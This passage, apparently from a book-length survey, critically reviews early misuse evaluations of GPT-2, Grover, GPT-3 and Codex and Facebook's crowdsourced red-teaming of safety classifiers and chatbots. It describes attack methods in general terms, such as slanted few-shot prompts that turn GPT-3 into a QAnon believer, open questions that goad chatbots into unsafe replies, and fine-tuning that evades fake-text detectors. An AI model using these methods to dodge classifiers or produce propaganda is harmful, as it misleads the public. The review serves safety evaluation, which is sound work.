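By the usual convention, a study can reliably detect a difference if it has an 80% chance of finding it significant at the 5% level. That requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.56 points here. The gap that mattered for the release was 0.19 points, about a third of that. To detect it reliably, Kreps and McCain would have needed roughly 1,700 respondents per model (2 × 2.8² × 2² / 0.19²), assuming a standard deviation of 2. With a standard deviation of 1.5, they would still have needed nearly 1,000.

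So the lack of significance did not show that the full model added no risk. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to 0.58. The data are consistent with the full model being no more credible than its predecessor, but also with an increase almost as large as the previous one. If the true gap was 0.19, a study of this size would have failed to detect it about five times in six. Kreps and McCain presumed that the difference would become significant with more respondents.

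OpenAI's argument was a little better than this, because it relied on the gap being small, not on its being statistically insignificant. The best single estimate of the gap was 0.19, which is small. But to rule out a meaningful increase, OpenAI needed to decide beforehand how large an increase it could accept and then survey enough people to exclude anything larger. If it had chosen half a point, these data would not have been enough to exclude a larger increase.

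The average may also have been the wrong thing to compare. A propagandist who discards the bad outputs cares only about the best ones, though the average matters more to someone running an unattended spam operation. Kreps and McCain found that the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. Of the full model's 200 respondents, 38 gave a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774-million-parameter model, but that difference could also be due to chance.

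Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) published the Cornell work in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, with a further experiment on partisanship. They found that readers' party loyalties affected how credible they found a story, and that reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. This is somewhat reassuring about the harm a single article can do. But the Brookings piece points out that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that spread disinformation during the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench attitudes more than to change them. A survey designed to detect changes of opinion would miss that effect.

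### Grover's comparison with human propaganda

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they had people rate machine-written propaganda against human-written propaganda, a comparison that OpenAI's partners had not made.

Zellers and colleagues began with a threat model from computer security. An adversary wants to publish false stories, either to earn advertising money or to spread a message, and a verifier, such as a social media platform, tries to detect them. The adversary needs control over what the stories say, which GPT-2 did not readily offer. The researchers therefore trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news, with each article divided into its web domain, date, authors, headline and body. Grover can generate some of these parts from the others. A user can enter a false headline and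 the name of a respected newspaper, get an article in that paper's style, and then have Grover improve the headline.

The largest Grover had the same design and size as the full GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training it at $25,000 and of gathering the data at $10,000, sums they thought real adversaries could easily afford.

The researchers took articles from reputable news sites and known propaganda sites, and had Grover write a version of each from the same headline and other details. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each article, with 100 articles in each of the four categories. Grover's versions of the reputable news scored below the originals, but its propaganda scored higher than the human propaganda for overall trustworthiness, by 2.42 to 2.19 out of 3, a statistically significant difference.

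The result is striking, but it is easy to read too much into it. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, a question that Zellers and colleagues acknowledge emphasises style. Grover had learned its style from thousands of news sites, so it may only have tidied up clumsy writing. It also kept less closely to the message, with raters scoring its versions 2.64 out of 3 for consistency with the headline, against 2.85 for the human propaganda. A propagandist might not want better style at the expense of the message. The comparison also covered only the quality of the finished articles, so it does not show how much labour Grover would have saved.

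### Detecting machine-written text

The harm fake text can do also depends on whether platforms can find and remove it. Zellers and colleagues trained detectors on 5,000 human and 5,000 machine articles, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The largest Grover distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, while the best of the other detectors reached 73%. Part of Grover's lead came from its size. Among detectors with roughly 350 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5% on articles from the largest generator and GPT-2 scored 70.1%.

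Detection works partly because of how these programs choose words. In nucleus sampling, the generator chooses only from the most likely words, those that together make up a share p of the total probability. People sometimes use less likely words. If each word a person writes has a probability p of being among the most likely, the chance that all n words of an article are among them is pⁿ. With p at 0.96, the chance is under 2% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words. A long text with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious. Zellers and colleagues think Grover was good at detecting its own output because it could best identify which words it would have excluded.

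OpenAI got its best detection results by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that is not designed to generate text. RoBERTa detected the full GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy, and it consistently did better than a GPT-2 model of equal size that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the same job. This weakened Zellers's claim that the generator itself is the best defence, since a defender could train RoBERTa on samples of GPT-2's text without having GPT-2.

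These accuracies depended on conditions that an adversary could change. Some of OpenAI's detectors, when trained on text from one sampling method, did little better than guessing on text from another, though training on nucleus samples largely fixed this. Short texts were also harder to detect, and accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without retraining a simpler detector, that detector's accuracy fell to 76%. CTEC also found, in a small sample, that fine-tuning had made its extremist outputs much harder for the public version of Grover to detect.

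Even 95% accuracy is much less useful than it sounds when machine-written text is rare. Laboratory tests use half human and half machine text. Suppose instead that a platform receives a million posts, 1,000 of them machine-written, and that its detector is equally accurate on both kinds.

| Accuracy | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
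| 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |

At 95% accuracy, the platform would wrongly accuse about 50 people for every machine-written post it caught. On these assumptions, flags start to be worth acting on at about 99.9% accuracy, the level OpenAI had called for in August.

To get around this problem, CTEC suggested judging accounts or networks instead of single posts. Grover missed most of the fine-tuned extremist text, but it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. CTEC argued that if Grover flags even 1 or 2% of an account's posts, investigators have reason to suspect a language model. This works if the false alarm rate is well below 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 posts by a human would draw about one flag, so an account with 20 flags on the same number of posts would stand out. CTEC's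 sample was too small to establish the rate that precisely.

Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to rely heavily on signals outside the text, such as when posts appear, how many accounts share an internet address and how those accounts are connected. These signals work equally well against human trolls. Their usefulness also suggests that writing was only one obstacle for a disinformation campaign, since a campaign with better text would still need accounts that platforms don't remove.

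### Time and expertise, with and without a model

In a short passage on future risk analysis, Solaiman and colleagues came close to defining uplift. They wrote that it was unclear how to compare two language models' potential for misuse, and suggested considering how much "time and expertise" people need to write a set amount of text to a set standard, with and without a model's help. This comparison holds the output constant and measures what the model saves. It also separates time from expertise, which matters because a model that saves a professional an hour poses a different sort of risk from one that lets a novice do a professional's work.

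None of OpenAI's GPT-2 partners measured how much time the model would save a writer, although the Cornell team already had readers and a rating scale, which were much of what it needed. If reading one GPT-2 output takes two minutes, choosing three good articles from 20 takes 40 minutes, or about 13 minutes per article. A paid writer might need an hour to write an article of the same quality, or might copy an existing one in a minute. Kreps and McCain could have given the same writing task to two groups, one with GPT-2 and one without, recorded their hours, and had readers rate the results without knowing which group had produced them.

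Measurement might well have shown that GPT-2 helped very little. OpenAI itself thought it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from the model without a good deal of human oversight. A measured result would have given its critics and defenders firmer evidence to argue over than the credibility of the best samples.

### What the experiments had in common with later evaluations

Set against the six features of a full dangerous-capability evaluation, the three projects had different strengths.

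| Feature | CTEC | Cornell | Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor and path to harm | Extremists without state backing, recruiting and signalling online | A propagandist with good English and some time | A publisher of false news, after money or influence |
| Comparison with no model | None | One real news article | Human propaganda, for quality only |
| Elicitation | Fine-tuning on each ideology | Hand-picking in one study, none in the other | A model built for the task |
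| Threshold | None | None | None |
| Bearing on a release | Informed OpenAI's decision | Informed OpenAI's decision | Informed the team's own decision |
| Outside testers | Yes | Yes | No, the developers tested their own model |

CTEC had the most realistic attacker, because it matched both the training material and the computing power to the group it was simulating. Grover had the most relevant comparison. No project combined the two, and none studied the path to harm beyond the finished text or the reader's opinion of it.

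The outside testers were also not fully independent. OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to report on their work every four weeks and to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Kreps paid for the Cornell research from her own research funds, but one of her co-authors on the journal article, Miles Brundage, worked for OpenAI.

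## Misuse testing of GPT-3 and Codex, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months, but it kept the weights of GPT-3 private. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI offered it through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' programs send prompts to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's text. This was close to the central access licensing that Brundage and colleagues had described in 2018.

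### What the API changed

Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published, but a developer that provides access through an API can turn applicants away, cut off customers who break the rules, limit how much text each account generates, block some outputs and log the rest. The harm someone could do with GPT-3 therefore depended partly on whether OpenAI would give that person an account and how soon it would notice the misuse.

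GPT-3 also changed the attacker's method. The Middlebury researchers at CTEC had fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model for each ideology to get extremist text. GPT-3 could perform a task given a few examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), so an attacker with an account no longer needed a collection of training texts, a rented machine or any programming skill.

The API had two drawbacks for safety work. It could not stop another group from training a similar model, as the copies of GPT-2 had already shown. Outside researchers also needed OpenAI's permission to test the model, because they could not download it as they could GPT-2.

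### OpenAI's assessment of GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In a short section on deliberate misuse, they followed the usual steps of a security assessment: identify the threats, estimate how likely each one is, and consider that likelihood together with the potential damage. The threats included misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. Many of these require people who can write well, a constraint that a good language model could remove. The paper reports no trials of these uses.

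OpenAI looked for evidence about attackers by continuing the forum monitoring it had begun with GPT-2. Discussion of misuse had risen and fallen with media coverage, and since the spring of 2019 OpenAI had seen fewer experiments and no successful deployments. Forum monitoring misses skilled, well-funded groups, so OpenAI also consulted professional threat analysts. It reported no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. The assessment was that language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text. This was an opinion about uplift rather than a measurement, but it used the right baseline, which was the means attackers already had.

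Brown and colleagues also considered the economics of misuse. If a disinformation bot writes sensible posts 99% of the time, 100 of every 10,000 posts are incoherent, and someone who wants to remove them all may have to read all 10,000. Generating 100 pages with GPT-3 took a few cents' worth of electricity, so checking the text could easily cost far more than producing it. They expected that researchers would eventually build more consistent and controllable models, and that malicious actors would then take more interest.

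The paper's one relevant experiment tested whether people could recognise machine-written news. The researchers took 25 headlines and subheadings from newser.com and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words, after showing each model three earlier articles as examples. A program selected the outputs to prevent hand-picking. For each model, about 80 Americans judged whether articles came from a person or a machine. Accuracy below is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so guessing would give 50%.

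| Parameters | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million, deliberately bad | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% |

The deliberately bad articles were a check that participants were paying attention. Readers did no better with longer texts, again scoring 52% on GPT-3 articles of about 500 words. Accuracy varied widely between articles, from 12% of judgements correct for the most deceptive GPT-3 article to 61% for the easiest one to spot.

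These readers knew that some articles might be machine-written, so people browsing the news would probably do worse. But the models were writing ordinary news and did not have to keep to a propagandist's message, which Zellers had thought was the laborious part. The experiment could show that GPT-3 had become hard to detect, but it would be a poor way to track its successors because a much better model might also score 50%. Brown and colleagues called the result "a concerning milestone" but did not tie it to any decision about access.

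### Extremist text without fine-tuning

Later in 2020 McGuffie and Newhouse tested GPT-3 at CTEC, with access through an OpenAI programme for academics. They tried a wider range of formats than they had with GPT-2:

- factual questions about extremist groups and about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory
- the same kind of questions after a few slanted examples
- discussion threads in the style of a defunct neo-Nazi forum
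- short comments in Russian
- manifestos

Without examples, GPT-3 answered questions about QAnon neutrally and mostly correctly. After three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view, it answered as a believer would. Prompting it this way took seconds, whereas fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken hours. GPT-3 could also continue a forum thread in several users' voices and start new threads on suitable topics. CTEC's GPT-2 models could not do this, and their output had always read like manifestos. GPT-3's Russian was less grammatical than its English but still understandable.

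GPT-3 had presumably learned this material from the web. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Breaking Defense that the training data included about 410 billion words and word fragments from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. He said this built a lot of "dangerous stuff" into the model.

To avoid cherry-picking, McGuffie and Newhouse took each published example from the first or second attempt at a prompt. This rules out searching through dozens of outputs, as a determined propagandist might, but it still makes the model look somewhat better than it is. If half of all outputs are convincing, two attempts will produce at least one convincing output 75% of the time. The researchers also chose the prompts and did not report how often outputs failed.

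McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that GPT-3 had a "vastly reduced barrier to entry" compared with GPT-2. This seems right for someone with an account, since a short prompt had replaced hours of technical work. But the conclusion compares two models, rather than extremists working with and without a model. They expected GPT-3 to reduce extremists' workload significantly, but did not time anyone doing the work.

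McGuffie and Newhouse wrote prompts to match four features of radicalising material identified in earlier research: it builds a strong group identity, gives the impression of a large and active movement, encourages people to take part anonymously, and regularly conveys stories that affect feelings and behaviour. They judged the results themselves and did not measure whether the text radicalised anyone. An experiment that tried to radicalise people would be unethical, but researchers could ask forum moderators or extremism experts to pick out the fake posts. McGuffie and Newhouse recommended a survey of how believable and effective such text was, much as CTEC had planned to do for GPT-2.

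They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the model. Their study could not test whether the safeguards were strong, because OpenAI had approved their access. A better test of the API would have been to pose as an ordinary customer, try to get an account, and measure how much extremist text they could generate before OpenAI stepped in.

### A disinformation campaign in six tasks

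CSET's study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021), tested which parts of a disinformation campaign's work GPT-3 could do. CSET identified six tasks common in such campaigns and tried GPT-3 on each. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to the model.

The researchers worked as what they called a human-machine team, in which a person wrote the prompt and could then edit the model's output or select from it. This was a more realistic test than full automation or a single prompt, because a propagandist with staff would have them work with the model.

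| Task | What the campaign wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story that develops a headline and fits a worldview | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a new point of view | Reasonably good with little oversight, in a small test |
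| Seeding | A new story that could become a conspiracy theory | Easily imitated QAnon's style, with unknown effect on followers |
| Wedging | Messages that target a group's members, to prompt action or deepen divisions | A team wrote credible messages in minutes, though GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages that change people's views | A team's messages shifted survey respondents' positions on two issues |

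GPT-3 needed the least help with short, repetitive messages, so it would probably be most useful for producing them in bulk. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) similarly reported that Ben Buchanan, a co-author of the study, saw the model's real power in its ability to scale. The fine-tuning result for longer stories shows that prompting had not made this older technique obsolete.

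Some of the model's faults also mattered less for disinformation than for legitimate uses. Its tendency to make false statements is hardly an obstacle for someone who wants to spread falsehoods. In a passage that Vice quotes, the researchers also observed that QAnon's messages are vague and sometimes nonsensical, so GPT-3's incoherence often suited them.

The persuasion survey came closest to measuring harm. It covered withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. GPT-3 wrote short messages and people chose which ones to use. After respondents read five of these messages, the percentage who opposed sanctions on China doubled.

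This result is striking, especially since Kreps and colleagues had found that reading GPT-2's news stories did little to change people's views on policy. The two findings may be compatible, because CSET's messages argued for a position while the GPT-2 texts imitated news reports. But a doubling is hard to interpret without the starting level. An increase from 10 to 20% would mean that a tenth of the audience changed their minds, while an increase from 30 to 60% would mean that nearly a third did. People also selected the messages, so the result shows that people and GPT-3 could write persuasively together, but not that the people would have done worse without the model.

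CSET regarded its results as a low-end estimate of what systems like GPT-3 could offer, because adversaries would have fewer scruples and more money, and with the right infrastructure could flood the internet with messages. This is reasonable for the quality of the writing, since a hostile government could spend months improving prompts and fine-tuning models. It is less convincing for the effect of a whole campaign, because real messages have to get past platforms' defences and compete for attention, whereas survey respondents are asked to read them. Skilled researchers who choose the best outputs may also do better than the average troll. CSET said it was hard to know whether adversaries would choose to use such systems fully.

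### The six tasks and a modern threat model

A modern evaluation based on a threat model would keep much of CSET's design, naming an actor, dividing the path to harm into steps and testing the model on each one. CSET focused on foreign governments and had the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign as a precedent. It thought that China and Russia could easily deploy a model like GPT-3 and could almost certainly train one, though with more difficulty. If so, OpenAI's control of its API would do little to stop the actors that most concerned CSET.

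The six tasks all concern what a campaign writes, not how it gets its messages in front of people. CSET recognised this when it recommended that defenders concentrate on infrastructure such as fake accounts instead of trying to identify machine-written text. A modern evaluation would also try to find out how much of the work lies in the writing. If writing takes up a share s of a campaign's labour, and a model makes it k times faster, the labour that remains is

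(1 − s) + s/k.

The same score on CSET's tasks could mean a small or large saving in labour, depending on how much of a disinformation campaign's work is writing. If writing becomes ten times faster, a campaign in which it is 20% of the work still needs 82% of its original labour, while one in which it is 70% needs only 37%.

CSET also did not decide beforehand what result would count as dangerous, and it graded performance in words such as "performs well". It had no comparison group doing the same tasks without GPT-3, so it could not estimate uplift.

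### Later experiments on persuasion

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) made part of the missing comparison in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*. They took six real articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. Americans read a real article, a GPT-3 article or no article, then said whether they agreed with the propaganda's main claims. The researchers registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a favourable result afterwards.

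According to The Debrief, agreement was 24.4% without an article, 47.4% after the real propaganda and 43.5% after GPT-3's. The real articles therefore raised agreement by 23 percentage points and GPT-3's by 19.1, or 83% as much. Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) adds that people could improve GPT-3's articles by editing the prompts and selecting the outputs, which under certain conditions made them as persuasive as the originals. This supports CSET's emphasis on the human-machine team.

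The effects were smaller on familiar policy questions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that model-written messages on subjects such as smoking bans and carbon taxes typically moved support by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as messages written by ordinary people. The effects were probably smaller partly because many readers have never heard a propagandist's claim about a foreign conflict, but already have views on a policy they have been arguing about for years. CSET's doubling is thus weak evidence about how far such messages would move opinion in a national election.

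GPT-3 could match human propaganda fairly closely by these measures, and newer models are more persuasive. Goldstein and colleagues thought that propagandists could create convincing content with limited effort, but they measured the effect on readers, not how much time writers would save.

### Codex and malicious code

In July 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a version of GPT fine-tuned on public code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper included a hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm and considers how likely and how severe each one is. The analysis covered bias, employment and over-reliance on faulty code as well as deliberate misuse.

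OpenAI tested Codex on several tasks involved in a cyberattack. Codex was not good at writing complete malicious programs, but it could write parts of them. It had no trouble writing code to encrypt every file in a folder, which both ransomware and ordinary security software do, though it struggled with code for some common attacks on websites and databases.

Chen and colleagues found that Codex was worse at finding security weaknesses than simple static analysis tools, which scan code for known kinds of flaw without running it. Codex did not give better or more efficient results than the tools did in any test. It also had no advantage over ordinary language models in writing phishing messages. OpenAI consulted threat analysts and monitored forums, where it found enthusiasm for code-writing models but no mention of using them to develop malware.

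OpenAI concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". This finding about uplift had more support than most earlier claims about uplift because OpenAI compared Codex with existing security tools. The evidence was strongest for finding vulnerabilities, where a conventional tool had done the same job. For writing malware, OpenAI described what Codex could and could not produce, but did not report having novices or experts attempt the work with and without Codex.

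Another experiment explains why complete programs were so difficult. Chen and colleagues asked Codex to write short programs that chained simple text operations, such as converting text to lower case. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two or three. At that rate, five extra operations would leave between 1/32 and 1/243 of the original success rate. Such a model would be of little use to a novice who needs a long working program. An expert could ask for the parts and assemble them, but would need less help.

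The finding depended on how hard OpenAI had tried to bring out the model's abilities. An appendix on whether Codex does what its user wants defines a model as capable of a task if prompting, a modest amount of fine-tuning or some other technique can bring the ability out. Codex also wrote worse code than it could when the prompt contained subtle mistakes, so poor output does not prove a lack of ability. Yet OpenAI's account of its security tests does not mention fine-tuning Codex on malicious code, the obvious next step under its own definition. Ordinary API customers might not have been able to do this, but someone with the weights could have.

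Chen and colleagues did not expect the reassuring result to last. They thought sufficiently capable models would excel at finding flaws that simple scanners miss, such as a program that lets the wrong user perform an action. They also worried that models could help produce malware that keeps changing its form to avoid detection, because a model can write many different programs that do the same thing. They believed that limiting access and monitoring for abuse could manage this threat in the near term but might not keep up with more capable models.

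They were right about the direction, as current AI systems can find and exploit software weaknesses far better than Codex could. Researchers have also built larger tests of how models respond to malicious requests. *Code Red!* (2025) describes one in which researchers write prompts for a range of harmful scenarios, people grade a sample of the replies, and a classifier trained on those grades scores the rest. This lets researchers compare many models. But the classifier judges how harmful a reply is, so it cannot show what a model that refuses could have written, or whether the code would work in a real attack.

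### From a hazard to a decision

A year after the Codex paper, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained OpenAI's method in more detail. The researchers adapted it from safety-critical systems engineering, where analysts normally know what a machine can do and how it may fail. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the researchers measured its capabilities before assessing the risks.

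The team tested Codex on increasingly demanding specifications. Codex gave encouraging results when a problem involved two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It also struggled with programs that spanned several modules, and it solved none of the problems that required coordinating several processes running at once. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was, on a five-level scale from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and each combination of likelihood and severity led to a decision.

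| Decision | Ratings that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: halt operations and fix the hazard at once | 1A to 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable: senior managers decide whether to take the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Tolerable once managers have looked at it | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Tolerable with no further check | 4C to 4E |

One worked example from Khlaaf and colleagues is the risk that malicious groups could use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. They rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow tasks. If a later model could do more, the probability would rise, and at 1C the developer would have to stop. A capability test could therefore change a risk rating, and the rating could force a decision, which is very nearly how the later thresholds work. But they had no fixed test score or skill level at which the rating would change, so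 analysts had to make that judgement after seeing the results.

The ratings were also rather coarse. A single death was enough for a "catastrophic" rating, so the category did not distinguish a fatal accident from the extreme harms that Shevlane and colleagues considered in 2023. Limits on use supposedly reduced the weapons risk from 1E to 3E, but both ratings lead to the same decision, and it is unclear why such limits would make a disaster less severe. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that how much each safeguard reduced the risk was still an open question.

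Many of the proposed safeguards depended on the API, including limits on the number of requests, output filters, monitoring for unusual use, and checks on what customers were doing. For the longer term, the researchers suggested removing some code libraries from the training data and refusing requests that a classifier marked as malicious. They also wanted developers to repeat capability evaluations throughout a product's life, since a reassuring result would apply only to the model and conditions tested.

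### The six features in the GPT-3 and Codex studies

CSET's study described an actor's work best, while the Codex analysis had the most useful comparison with existing tools and most clearly linked a finding to a decision. The table's Codex column combines the 2021 tests with the 2022 framework.

| Feature | OpenAI on GPT-3 | CTEC | CSET | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor and path to harm | Actors by skill and a list of misuses, without steps | Far-right extremists recruiting online | Foreign governments, with six writing tasks | Actors by skill, with several kinds of cyberattack |
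| Comparison with no model | Analysts' opinion, and human news for quality | Only with GPT-2 | No timed group working without the model | Conventional tools, for finding vulnerabilities |
| Elicitation | Three example articles | Varied prompts, one or two attempts | Prompting, human selection and some fine-tuning | Prompting |
| Threshold | None | None | None | Decisions tied to risk ratings, but no fixed capability level |
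| Bearing on a release | No stated link | No stated link | No stated link | Informed plans for safeguards on the API |
| Outside testers | No, though outside analysts advised | Yes, with OpenAI's permission | Yes, with OpenAI's permission | No, though outside analysts advised |

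## Crowdsourced red-teaming of dialogue models, 2019 to 2021

While OpenAI and its partners were posing as propagandists and hackers, researchers at Facebook were paying members of the public to break systems for online conversation. They were concerned about offensive language, which had led Microsoft to shut down its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch. They called their method "build it, break it, fix it", after a programming contest.

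### From secure programming to language

In 2015, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues ran three contests with 116 teams, which they described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016). Most security contests rewarded people only for breaking or patching software, but Ruef and colleagues also wanted to know who could write secure software. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. Teams wrote a program to a published specification, such as a pair of programs for a bank and its cash machine, then searched one another's code for defects, and finally repaired their own.

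The scoring rules encouraged thorough attacks. A security failure was worth four times as many points as an ordinary error, and teams that found the same defect had to split the points, which encouraged them to look for obscure ones. A reference program checked the reports automatically. In the largest contest, it rejected 15,314 of the 24,796 test cases that teams submitted.

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes an exercise in which some researchers built language-processing systems for tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and others, called "breakers", wrote sentences to make those systems fail. The breakers were testing whether the systems could handle language unlike their training data, rather than playing malicious users.

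### Facebook's loop

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, replaced the research teams with crowdworkers and ran the cycle several times. The crowdworkers attacked a classifier of offensive messages rather than a chatbot. A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance.

1. Build. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, some of them toxic.
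2. Break. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but expected the classifier to pass as safe. They saw its verdict at once. Each worker could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point.
3. Fix. After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers trained a new classifier on them and on the older data. They added nine harmless messages for every offensive one.
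4. Repeat. In the second and third rounds, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

| Round | Workers' average score out of 5 | Messages that got through | Successful attacks containing profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 18% | 1.2% |

The classifier became harder to fool, but 18% is still a high success rate for an attacker who can keep trying. If each message had an independent 18% chance of success, someone who sent ten would get at least one through about 86% of the time.

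The researchers also asked crowdworkers for 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat, which produced a rather easy test. About 18% of these messages contained profanity, many times the share among the successful attacks. In a sample from the first round, attackers used negation about twice as often as people writing without a classifier, and they more often used figurative language or facts about the world that the reader had to know.

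### What the F1 scores mean

Dinan and colleagues scored their classifiers by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive. Recall (R) is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The original classifier had a precision of 85.3% and a recall of 81.5% on the Wikipedia comments, for an F1 of just over 83%. Accuracy would have been misleading because about nine in ten messages were harmless. A classifier that labeled every message harmless would be about 90% accurate, but its recall and F1 would be zero.

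| Test | Original classifier | With 3,000 ordinary offensive messages added | With 3,000 successful attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero because it had passed every offensive message in the researchers' test as safe, so its recall had to be zero. Even an excellent classifier would score zero on its own misses. The comparison between 41.8 and 67.6 is more informative because those two classifiers had received the same number of extra messages and differed only in whether the writers had been trying to beat a classifier.

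The improvement came with more false alarms on the Wikipedia comments. The final classifier caught slightly more of the offensive messages, but its precision fell to 71.4%, meaning that about 29% of its flags were wrong, compared with 15% for the original. That difference would matter a good deal to a website that deletes whatever the classifier flags.

The score of 67.6 probably overstates how well the final classifier would hold up, because workers had written those attacks against its predecessor. When workers attacked the final classifier by adding an offensive reply to a piece of dialogue, their average score went back up to 2.89. The dialogue allowed a new kind of attack, since a phrase that is innocent on its own can be cruel as an answer to certain questions. Retraining had fixed the weaknesses that people had already found, but it protected the classifier much less well against a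 new kind of attack.

### Provoking the chatbot itself

The 2019 loop was about detecting abusive messages from people. A year later, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to goad several chatbots into unsafe replies, which was much closer to what had happened to Tay. Most of the bots were versions of Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters.

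Each conversation had 14 messages, half of them from the bot. The worker marked every reply as safe or unsafe, and for unsafe ones guessed whether almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half of the population would agree. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. DeepMind later used the dataset in its automated red-teaming.

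Xu and colleagues also studied what made attackers successful, which few of the misuse studies had done. Workers usually started by swearing, which existing classifiers caught easily. After new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about a fifth, and the workers' own messages became less offensive. The odds also rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, apparently because workers were learning that bot's weaknesses. Practice in earlier conversations also helped, and the workers who chose to return had been better from the start.

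A low failure rate in red-teaming may mean that the bot is robust, or that the testers had poor instructions, little practice and short conversations.

For the main safety test, the researchers had each system write the next reply in 180 of the adversarial conversations. Three people judged every reply. The protected systems used classifiers to check both the user's message and the bot's draft. If a classifier flagged either, the bot changed the subject.

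| System | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% |
| With a classifier from the 2019 work | 78.2% |
| With a newer classifier, without the new attack data | 87.2% |
| With a classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% |
| With that classifier and a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

The improvement from 55.0% to 94.4% is far too large to be due to chance. People showed no significant preference between the protected and unprotected versions, so the protection did not make the bot noticeably duller. The two points added by the last step, the topic filter, could easily be noise, because with 180 replies, 94.4% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90 to 97%.

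A failure rate per reply can also make a system sound safer than it is. If 5.6% of replies to a hostile user are unsafe and failures are independent, a conversation with seven replies has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.944⁷) of containing at least one unsafe reply. At a rate of 3.4%, the chance is about 22%. The test conversations came from attacks on other versions of the bot, and workers had not attacked the finished system live, so Xu and colleagues could not say how well it would do against people who had time to probe it.

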